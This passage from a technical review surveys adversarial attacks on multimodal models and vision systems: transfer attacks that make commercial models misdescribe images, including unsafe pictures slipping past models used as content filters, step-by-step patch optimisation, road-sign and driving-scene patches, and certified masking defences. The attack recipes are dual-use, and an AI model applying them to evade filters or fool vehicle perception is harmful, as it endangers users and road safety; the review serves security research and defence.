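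Among these models, Sonnet and Flash-Lite are smaller versions, not their makers' strongest. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have public parameters, although the team used none of them to build the attack. Resistance also varied widely across a second group of 14 models, where O-Attack averaged 81.7% but reached only 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

The altered pictures also lowered six commercial models' average accuracy on specific questions, from 60.7% with clean pictures to 16.1%, although the attack had not been optimised for any of those questions.

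### Longer reasoning and unsafe images

Nie and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning protects two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It gave no consistent protection at any of five settings. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, though that rise may be due to chance if this test also used about 100 images. It is plausible that longer reasoning would not help, because the model still reasons from the same misleading features.

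The team then asked both models whether pictures contained a particular kind of unsafe content. The pictures came from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image filters, and covered illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 detected the unsafe content in 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and 9.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models explained their answers with harmless descriptions, in one case describing a violent scene as a decorated kitchen.

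A transfer attacker uploads only one finished picture, which would rarely trigger such a filter. But the experiment used general-purpose models as filters, while a platform may combine a specialised classifier with user reports and human reviewers.

### VISTA asks a model where to attack

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that addresses the problem that models rely on different parts of a picture. VISTA covers small parts of the source picture with a grey square, one at a time, and records how a multimodal model's answers change. For each square, one prompt asks the model to describe the picture, another asks whether it shows the target, and a third tries to persuade the model that it does. With 40 squares and one description of the uncovered picture, this takes 121 queries. The attack then puts more of its perturbation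 where covering the picture changed the answers most, and optimises it on eight open encoders.

VISTA-Victim sends these questions to the target, which costs 15 to 21 cents per image. VISTA-Proxy sends them to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the target. The table shows success rates on 100 image pairs with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
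|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The questions made a large difference only on Claude, where VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 70% to 19% without the map of sensitive regions. The small gap between the two versions suggests that an open model can provide most of the information that the target would. An older attack that refines its picture only by querying the target succeeded on at most 3% of images with about 800 queries.

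At a perturbation budget of 8/255, VISTA-Victim had a success rate of 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5% on Claude. In a test on 50 images, averaging neighbouring pixels cut its success rate on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression had almost no effect.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's pictures by hand through the companies' ordinary web pages and reported 92% success. This shows that the attack can still work after whatever processing those pages apply. The 92% is not a reliable estimate of how often it does, because the researchers selected the pictures and the same attack averaged 79% in the main test.

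### When two descriptions match

All these percentages depend on another language model, which acts as a judge. The attacked model describes the altered picture and the target picture, and the judge, which is given only the two descriptions, compares them and assigns a score from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as success. Their instructions to the judge assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a general theme.

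A description can match the target and still include much of the source image. When the team altered a picture of a motorboat so that models would describe it as sheep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Qwen 3.5 described the same picture as surreal and digitally manipulated. A high score therefore means that the main subject of the description has changed, but the description may still mention that something looks wrong.

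Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set the threshold at 0.3, which they say follows earlier work. Their results for VISTA-Victim at other thresholds show how much this matters:

| Score needed for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lower threshold is defensible, because three people read 300 of the answers without seeing the judge's decisions, and their majority verdict agreed with the 0.3 threshold 94% of the time. But a description can match the general subject of the target picture and still get many details wrong. The researchers also assigned three keywords to each target picture, and GPT-5's descriptions contained or implied all three for only 22% of VISTA-Victim's images.

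M-Attack's apparent decline from over 90% to 29.1% may therefore be partly due to stricter scoring. With a threshold of 0.3, it still succeeded on 96% of images on GPT-5, a newer model than those in its own paper. But scoring cannot explain why M-Attack reached 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the test with the stricter threshold and only 9% in the one with the looser threshold. The picture pairs, image sizes and surrogates may all have affected the results.

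Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, which counted as successful if it spoiled the model's description. It succeeded on 81.7% of images on GPT-5.4, compared with 52% for O-Attack's targeted version at 8/255, but the untargeted goal is easier. Their budget was also looser, since 8/255 was an average over the image and important regions could change by more.

The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Nie and colleagues warn against applying results from one model version to others in the same family.

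### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Other research seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) optimised images to jailbreak models for harmful requests in general, using more than 40 open multimodal models. The images worked on the model or models used to build them, but hardly ever on others. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the surrogate did not make a target easier to jailbreak. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-copies, such as two training stages of the same model.

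Both results can hold because the attacks have different goals. Zhang and colleagues divide transfer to a multimodal model into two steps. The perturbation has to change the features in the target's image encoder, and that change then has to pass through the language model and alter the answer. The second step is comparatively easy for an attack like O-Attack, because the altered features resemble those of an ordinary photograph and the language model describes them as it normally would.

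A jailbreak must make the language model act against its training. The attacker finds the image by following gradients through a particular language model, and the features the image produces need not resemble those of any real picture. There is little reason to expect another language model to respond to them in the same way, which would explain why a shared encoder did not help the attack transfer.

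The unsafe-image test fits this account. Claude Opus 4.8 passed a violent picture as safe because it described the scene as something harmless, and it applied its rules correctly to that description. This explanation is still an inference, because Nie and colleagues did not try to jailbreak their targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not try to make a model mistake one scene for another.

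## Adversarial patches designed and scored on a computer

A printed patch has to work in scenes and from viewpoints that the attacker cannot know in advance, so designers look for one pattern that works on average over many simulated views.

### The patch objective

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used this approach to design a sticker that makes classifiers report a toaster. They looked for the pattern p that maximises

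E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, x is a photograph, l is a position in it, and t is a transformation that sets the patch's size and angle. A pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, and E is the average over random choices of x, l and t.

Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 2% in one photograph counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80% in another, so the search gives a lot of weight to photographs where the patch still fails. Averaging over photographs also makes the patch universal, meaning it can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. One person could design it and post it online for others to print.

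Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because it is more prominent to a classifier than any real object. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most prominent object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked much less well. When the team made the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, it kept much of its effect.

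### One optimisation step

Averaging over random changes is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, where they used it to alter whole images and the surfaces of three-dimensional objects. For a patch, one step works as follows.

1. The attacker draws a batch of photographs, for example 40, and picks a random position, size and angle for the patch in each.
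2. The attacker pastes in the patch, runs the model on all 40 pictures and records the log-probability of "toaster" for each.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of each log-probability with respect to the patch. Resizing and rotating turn each pixel of the finished picture into a weighted mix of nearby patch pixels, so the calculation passes that pixel's gradient back to those patch pixels with the same weights.
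4. The attacker averages the 40 gradients, changes the patch slightly in that direction and clips any colour value that has left the allowed range.

In symbols, with B pictures in the batch, the attacker follows

(1/B) Σ ∇ₚ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, xᵢ, lᵢ, tᵢ)).

The next step uses a new batch. When a detail helps at only one angle, different pictures push it in different directions and the changes mostly cancel out, while details that help in most views build up.

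Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 altered photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of resizing, rotation, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. The test drew its transformations from the same distribution as the design process, so the result shows that the optimisation worked but gives little evidence about whether real cameras produce similar changes. The team acknowledges that capturing the true distribution would require modelling all the physics, so an attacker has to approximate it. A broader approximation generally requires a larger alteration, because the image must survive more kinds of change.

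### Unprintable colours and fine detail

The objective so far allows any colour in any pixel. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Cameras blur fine detail, so black and white stripes one pixel wide may reach the model as plain grey. Attackers usually add one penalty for unprintable colours and another for fine detail. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used both penalties in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* to design a patch that hides people from a detector.

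The non-printability score adds up the distance from each patch pixel to the nearest colour that the printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ min over c of |p_ij − c|,

where c runs over a list of printable colours. The total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ √((p_ij − p_i+1,j)² + (p_ij − p_i,j+1)²).

Total variation is zero for a single-colour patch and high for a grainy one. The attacker chooses weights for the two penalties and the attack's own loss, then minimises the weighted sum. Too much weight on total variation produces a smooth patch that does not fool the model.

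The choice of penalties depends on how the attacker displays the patch. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) displayed their patch on a screen in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, so they kept the smoothness penalty and dropped the one that keeps colours printable.

### Losses for hiding an object

A detector reports many objects at once, so a patch that looks like a toaster may only add a toaster to the list. To hide an object, the attacker needs a different loss. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes two general options. The attacker can raise the detector's overall loss, which causes errors of any kind, or lower the loss computed as if the correct answer were "nothing here".

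Many detectors also give each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object at all. Thys and colleagues minimised the highest such score in the picture:

L_obj = max over boxes b of objectness(b).

Minimising the maximum score lowers the boxes' scores in turn. Suppose a detector reports every box that scores above 0.5, and three boxes around a person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering only the first score to 0.4 would not hide the person, because the detector would still report the second box. But once the first score falls below 0.7, the second becomes the maximum and the search starts to lower it. An attacker can also minimise the score for one category, such as "person", or a combination of the category and box scores. An appearing attack instead raises the score of the category that the attacker wants the detector to report.

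### Working without the target's parameters

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the gradients of these losses on surrogate models and rely on the patch to transfer. Brown and colleagues designed a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, using 400 random photographs for each patch size. The patch still worked on the fifth classifier, but a patch that must produce a chosen label on an unfamiliar model, in any scene and position, has to be much larger than one made for a single picture and a known model. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) used the same ensemble method to build a set of ready-made patches for testing other classifiers.

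The attacker can also test candidate patches on the target itself. *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites the example of PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the patch's position and texture. A program tries out choices, receives a score for each and gradually favours those that score well. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient from queries, as attacks on whole images do. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes one tool for this and another for averaging over random transformations.

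A patch has fewer values to search than a full picture. A 50-by-50 colour patch has 7,500, about a twentieth as many as a 224-by-224 colour photograph. But the attacker has to test each candidate patch in many scenes and positions to measure its average performance, and these extra tests can cancel out the benefit of the smaller search.

In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2026) replaced the gradient with a language model. Their system makes a detector report a stop sign where a person would see abstract art. One language-model agent writes a description, an image generator draws the patch from it, and a second agent chooses where to put the patch in a photograph of the scene. The system runs the target detector on the edited photograph. If the detector's confidence in "stop sign" is too low, or if another language model rates the patch as too conspicuous, a third agent suggests changes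 and the process repeats.

In six street scenes, these patches succeeded 79% to 91% of the time, averaged over three detectors, while older patches designed with gradients succeeded 3% to 17% of the time. The feedback accounts for much of the difference. In one scene, the average success rate was 5% when the system generated and placed patches without testing them, and 81% with the full loop.

However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage. The loop stops when a patch fools the detector in a given photograph, and the success rate appears to come from that same photograph. It therefore measures how often the search finds a patch that works in one picture. The older patches came from other studies and had not been adapted to these scenes. Xing and colleagues found that the scene matters a great deal. The detector identified one patch from an earlier method as a stop sign with 80%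 confidence in one street but did not detect it in another.

### Patches on photographed road signs

Most early scores came from pasting a patch flat into a photograph, at full brightness and often in a place where no sticker could be. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this affects the scores. For each of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs, the researchers worked out how a real sticker on the sign would look.

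They located four points on the edge of each sign and used them to tilt and stretch the patch to match the sign's perspective. For the lighting, they changed every patch value P to

αP + β,

where β is the brightness below which the darkest fifth of the sign's pixel values fall, and α is the gap between β and the level that the brightest fifth exceed. If those levels are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, a black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one 0.5, so the patch loses 60% of its contrast.

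To check the method, the team photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch. The simulated patches typically differed in brightness from the real ones by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation is much closer to reality than a flat overlay, but not exact.

The attacks were white-box and used one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or misclassified a sign that it had found without the patch. For comparison, the team also ran a simpler kind of simulation, common in earlier work, that placed a drawing of a sign at a random position on a background photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees.

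| Patch | Detector | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation | Realistic, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 × 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 56.1% | 23.5% |
| 10 × 20 inches | YOLOF | 91.1% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| 10 × 20 inches | DINO | 72.6% | 38.4% | 0.1% |
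| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overestimated success in every row, by up to 50 percentage points on ordinary detectors. It also did little to show which signs were vulnerable, since the two success rates had no clear relationship across types of sign. It ranked the patch sizes correctly, but its percentages are poor predictions. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, more than any change to the geometry did.

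Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. That is fair for the smallest patch, but the largest, which is about the size used in earlier studies of stop signs, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on ordinary detectors. The team replies that patches this large are easy to see. Brown and colleagues had already argued that their visibility may not matter, since many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and a passer-by may take a patch for art.

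The low rates on adversarially trained detectors surprised the team, who checked whether the attacks were too weak. Designing a separate patch for each sign raised the success of the smallest patch to 16% on Faster R-CNN and 28% on YOLOF, but only to 3% on DINO. The team still calls for more research before anyone relies on adversarial training as a defence.

The sizes in inches are partly guesses, because the team could not tell from a photograph how large a sign was and assumed the standard size for an expressway. Stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches, and the share of the sign that a 10-inch patch covers is four times as large on a 24-inch sign as on a 48-inch one.

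### Patches in a driving simulator

A street photograph shows an object from one position, but a driving simulator can show it from any position and in any weather, and can repeat the scene exactly with a different patch. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the CARLA simulator to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. The attacks covered vehicles, people and road signs, and some repainted a whole car instead of adding a patch.

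For each attack in the main comparison, they rendered 7,200 images, combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. With further tests of single factors, this came to 8,256 evaluations. They defined attack success as

1 − (recall with the attack / recall without it),

where recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If recall falls from 90% to 45%, the attack's success rate is 50%.

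The strongest attacks on vehicles, such as the camouflage pattern ACTIVE, exceeded 70% on some detectors, while other vehicle attacks stayed below 20%, as did most attacks on people. Lian and colleagues think this is because designers optimised the vehicle patterns for three-dimensional objects seen from all sides, whereas most of the patterns for people are flat patches that work only under particular conditions. AdvTexture, the most effective attack on people, does account for the third dimension.

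Most of the attacks did worse than in their original papers, and most had little effect on recent detectors such as the newer YOLO models and RTMDet. Lian and colleagues suggest that the detectors are harder to fool and the viewing conditions more demanding, but their comparison doesn't separate the two. Poor transfer probably lowered the scores too, because the patterns came from earlier work and each had been optimised on at most a few detectors, not on most of the 48 tested. The low scores are therefore good evidence that old patches don't work on every detector, but weaker evidence about how well a new patch designed for a current detector would work.

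### One patch from many viewpoints

Unlike CARLA, whose streets are artificial, *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a three-dimensional model of a real place, built from photographs. The model represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Yuan and Zhang design a patch for one view, attach it to an object in the model and then move a virtual camera around. The patch stays the same throughout, as a printed one would.

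To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then rendered the model from each photograph's viewpoint. They also tried a flat overlay, which warps the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it onto the picture. The table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
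|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
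| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The overlay's worst error was at close range and a steep angle, where it predicted about 60% success but the printed patch almost never worked. AdvScene predicted this case correctly. However, AdvScene's near-perfect overall average overstates its accuracy, because overestimates of about 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres partly cancel underestimates elsewhere. Oddly, at steep angles the printed patch failed at under 1 metre but did very well at 1 to 3 metres, perhaps because the two distance groups contain photographs of different objects.

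Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes, 59 of single objects and 28 of streets with traffic signs. The success of attacks meant to produce a particular label fell sharply as the camera moved away from the view they were designed for. Attacks that only had to cause an error or hide the object worked over a wider range of views. In the street scenes, the range was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side.

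The street results warrant more caution than the single-object results. A car's camera sees most signs from more than 3 metres away, where the method was least accurate, and the check with printed patches used only a classifier, while the street tests used detectors.

The same renders show which design techniques help a patch keep working when the view changes. Without expectation over transformation, a patch almost never succeeded outside its original view. Simulating changes in position, size, angle and perspective brought most of the benefit, while simulating only blur and noise brought almost none. Changing the weight of the printability penalty made little difference, and the smoothness penalty helped slightly. But the renders were never printed, so they can't show whether the printability penalty helps a printed patch.

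### Driving scenes and multimodal models

Some researchers want multimodal models to interpret traffic and plan a car's actions. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attacks such models with a small patch meant to make them report a stop sign that is not there.

The attack starts with one photograph of a driving scene. GPT-4o picks a surface where an advertisement or painting would look plausible, such as the side of a parked vehicle. The attacker then optimises the patch much as M-Attack does, using three versions of CLIP, random crops and a picture of a stop sign as the target, but every crop includes the patch. The patch shrinks during optimisation until it covers about 1% of the photograph.

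The patch is unusual because it may not change any colour value by more than 16/255. It faintly alters a surface already in the photograph, and each scene needs its own patch. Its faintness makes it harder to notice than Brown's toaster sticker, but also harder to reproduce, since a printer and a camera can easily introduce errors as large as the alteration.

The models had to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision in each of 992 edited photographs from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. The attack succeeded if another model judged that the answer matched a stop sign. It succeeded on 40.3% of the photographs with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1, 25.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17.7% with o3 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. M-Attack, restricted to a patch of the same size, reached 29.4% on GPT-4o. All these models are more than a year old.

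*PhysPatch* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, also tests planning by having the models choose between braking, accelerating, turning and going straight. The success rate was 37.4% on GPT-4o and 17.5% on o3. According to the paper, an attack counts only if the model acts because of the stop sign and the answer scores at least 0.7. But the judge's instructions allow a score of 0.7 to 0.9 for any answer that mentions a stop sign in the context of traffic, even if it does not say that the car stops. The planning figures may therefore include answers that mentioned the false sign without choosing to brake.

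All these rates come from edited image files, as do the paper's tests of defences and of other false signs. The only physical test used photographs of ten scenes with a printed patch, shown to four models. The attack succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts with the edited files and in 8 of 40 with the photographs. For this trial, the team simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees, changes in size and light, and partial covering of the patch. The targets were general-purpose models answering a question about one picture, and no car drove past any of the patches. The team left out models built for driving, arguing that these work only in narrow settings.

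### What simulators leave out

Each simulation omits some physical effects. REAP's lighting formula applies equally to the whole patch, so it cannot represent a shadow across half of it or glare from a glossy surface. CARLA simulates sun and rain but not a printer's colour errors. AdvScene leaves out changing light, weather, motion blur, reflections, printing errors and camera-specific processing. None of the four studies tested a complete driving system, which may combine several cameras with radar or laser sensors.

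These omissions can make an attack look better than it is, but averaging over many conditions can make it look worse. An attacker who wants to fool one camera can choose a well-lit sign on a straight road, and does not need the patch to work in rain or from behind. An average over ten kinds of weather and eight directions does not show how well the patch works where the attacker would use it.

Scores for single pictures are also a poor guide to how well a patch works against a moving camera, which records the same sign many times. Success depends strongly on distance and angle, which change little from one picture to the next, so a patch that hides a sign in 40% of pictures may fail completely over one stretch of road and hide the sign in every picture over another. If each picture were an independent trial, the chance of hiding the sign in 20 pictures in a row would be about one in 90 million.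 How much a hidden stretch matters depends on where it lies and on how many clear views the car needs before it brakes.

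## What can be proved about defences against patches

A proof can cover every patch up to a given size, whereas simulations and printed trials can test only the patches that someone has designed. Such proofs are possible because a patch changes only one area of the picture. If a defence blanks out that area, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. A faint perturbation spread over the whole picture leaves no unaltered area for the model to use.

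A defence can mask the image in many positions, so that at least one mask covers the patch completely, without knowing where the patch is. This produces many predictions, and it isn't obvious which is correct. A majority vote fails because most masks miss the patch. Choosing the prediction that disagrees with the rest also fails, because an attacker who knows the masks can design a patch that causes a wrong prediction under one of them. *PatchCleanser*, by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal (USENIX Security 2022), solves this problem with a second round of masking.

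### Two rounds of masking

1. The defence applies each mask in turn and records the model's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeps it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

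Suppose that a patch makes a model label a dog as a cat. Most masks miss the patch, so the label stays "cat", but the mask that covers it changes the label to "dog". Adding a second mask doesn't change "dog", because the patch is already covered. If another first mask leaves the patch visible and results in "fox", one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label to "dog", so "fox" fails the test.

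For the proof, let x be the clean picture, x′ the same picture with a patch, and y the correct label. Let f(x, m₁, m₂) be the model's label when masks m₁ and m₂ are both in place. The proof needs two conditions:

- For every possible position of the patch, some mask in the set covers it completely.
- f(x, m₁, m₂) = y for every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

Let m\* be a mask that covers the patch. With m\* in place, x and x′ look identical, so for every mask m

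f(x′, m\*, m) = f(x, m\*, m) = y.

The defence can return a label at any of its three steps, and the label is y each time:

- **Step 1.** All the one-mask labels agree. The label under m\* is y, so they all are.
- **Step 2.** A minority label passes the test. The defence has tried its mask with every second mask, including m\*, and that pair gives y. Since all the two-mask labels agree, the label is y.
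- **Step 3.** No minority label passes. If the majority label were wrong, m\* would be in the minority. All its two-mask labels are y, so it would have passed at step 2. The majority label must therefore be y.

The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker found it. The guarantee therefore holds against black-box attackers, and even against attackers who have the model's parameters and know the defence.

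### The cost of 666 predictions

If the masks are m pixels wide and start s pixels apart, they cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels takes up about 2% of a 224-by-224 picture. A 6-by-6 grid needs masks 64 pixels wide to cover this patch in every position, and each mask hides 8% of the picture. Checking the second condition takes 36 predictions with single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with pairs, or 666 in all.

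This check uses test pictures with known labels. In everyday use, a picture needs only 36 predictions if the prediction is the same under every mask. Pictures still took an average of 0.67 seconds each on one graphics card, which is too slow to check every frame of a car's video. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but each mask then had to be larger, and the share of pictures with a guarantee fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

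### How many pictures get a guarantee

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check. It is a lower bound on accuracy against any patch of the assumed size, since the model may still classify a picture that fails the check correctly under every real attack.

Earlier provable defences used models that examine small pieces of a picture separately, which made them less accurate. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, the best of these defences, PatchGuard, had an ordinary accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. PatchCleanser had an ordinary accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The same model without a defence had an ordinary accuracy of 84.8%.

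Progress on this test has since been slow. Saha and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 64.9% in 2023 by training the model on partly hidden pictures. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% in *CertMask*, with an ordinary accuracy of 84.5%, using a single round of masking. In their main setting, six masks cover each possible patch position. When the masked pictures receive different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times.

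The theorems in *CertMask* establish only that the masks cover every position often enough. They do not rule out a patch that makes six of the other masked pictures agree on a wrong label. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that *PatchCleanser* measured for Minority Reports, an older one-round method that guarantees only an alarm. The 75.5% should not count as a guarantee of the right label until someone proves that the voting rule is safe. A single round may also take a lot of computation, since *CertMask*'s own formula requires 1,176 masks at these settings.

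Certified detection guarantees an alarm, which is easier than guaranteeing the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to pictures that the model gets wrong even without a patch. But an attacker can set off the alarm, and a driverless car has nobody to take over when it goes off.

### Traffic signs

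Double masking works much less well when the correct answer depends on a small detail. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it on 2,000 pictures of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%. A mask large enough to cover the patch can also hide the symbol in the middle of the sign. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with masks at the edge and 50% to 59% with the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because a 30 and an 80 look the same with the digits hidden.

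The team then trained the ResNet-50 on signs hidden by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. The proof applies to any classifier, so it still holds after the new training.

The defence raised the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% for the ordinary, undefended network to 6.3% for the retrained network with double masking. Since a car passes far more clean signs than attacked ones, the extra errors could do more harm than the attacks that the defence prevents.

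The team also tested real digital patches, which it had designed against the undefended networks. The ordinary network's accuracy was 76.6% with no defence. Double masking lowered this slightly, to 74.6%, but the retrained network with double masking reached 85.7%.

### Pictures that arrive with a patch

Certified accuracy describes a test set. It doesn't tell someone running a camera whether the label for the latest picture is safe, because the check needs the correct label, which nobody has at that point. Using the model's own answer instead fails when a patch has fooled the model. If the patch makes the model answer "cat", covering it with a mask changes the answer to "dog", and the check fails. Double masking may still return "dog", but the operator cannot tell whether this answer is guaranteed.

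In *MRCert* (2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues address this by checking combinations of up to four masks. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-pixel patches. MRCert returned the right label with a guarantee for 24.8% of the patched pictures that the undefended model got wrong. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none.

On clean pictures, MRCert had a lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE (39.5% compared with 53.4%), while both had an ordinary accuracy of about 81%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. The guarantee assumes that a picture contains at most one patch of the expected size. It protects the answer the model would have given without the patch, even if that answer is wrong.

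### Object detectors and robots

A detector has to find every object in a picture, so its guarantees apply to individual objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws horizontal and vertical lines across the picture, blanks out everything on one side of a line and runs the detector on the rest. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defence works without information about the patch's size or shape, although certifying an object requires assuming both.

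For each certified object, the defence will output a box of the right category that overlaps the object by a set minimum, though the box may fit badly. This protects only against hiding attacks, because the defence keeps all the boxes from the original picture, including any that an appearing attack has added.

An earlier method, DetectorGuard, could certify about 30% of the objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch covered only 1% of the image and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many and lost about 1% of performance on images without patches. But it is slow because the detector has to process the parts of the image on both sides of each dividing line. With 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, that means 120 partial images per frame.

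*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends double masking to models that control robots. Such a model outputs movements, which rarely match exactly under different masks, so the defence checks whether they agree within a tolerance measured on clean runs. If every step passes, each movement is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch hidden. That guarantees a completed task only if a further condition holds about how the robot performs with masked images. The patch must also stay below a fixed size in every camera view, which is a demanding assumption for a wrist camera because the patch looks larger as the arm approaches it.

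### Defences without a proof

Some defences look for the patch, for example by its sharp texture or unusual statistics, and erase it. *DisPatch* (2025) uses an image generator to repaint the picture, replacing the patch with something harmless. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine unproven defences with the two certified ones. The table shows some of its results for detecting people with YOLOv3. They are measured by average precision, which falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

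| Defence | Proof? | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| NutNet | No | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| NAPGuard | No | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| PAD | No | 86.6% | 80.2% |
| SAC | No | 61.9% | 58.5% |
| DetectorGuard | Yes | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes | 69.2% | 68.9% |

The best unproven defences did much better than the certified ones in this test, and some are fast. SAC takes 0.04 seconds per picture and NutNet 0.07, though PAD takes about 30 seconds. But the attacker had not designed the patches to get past any defence.

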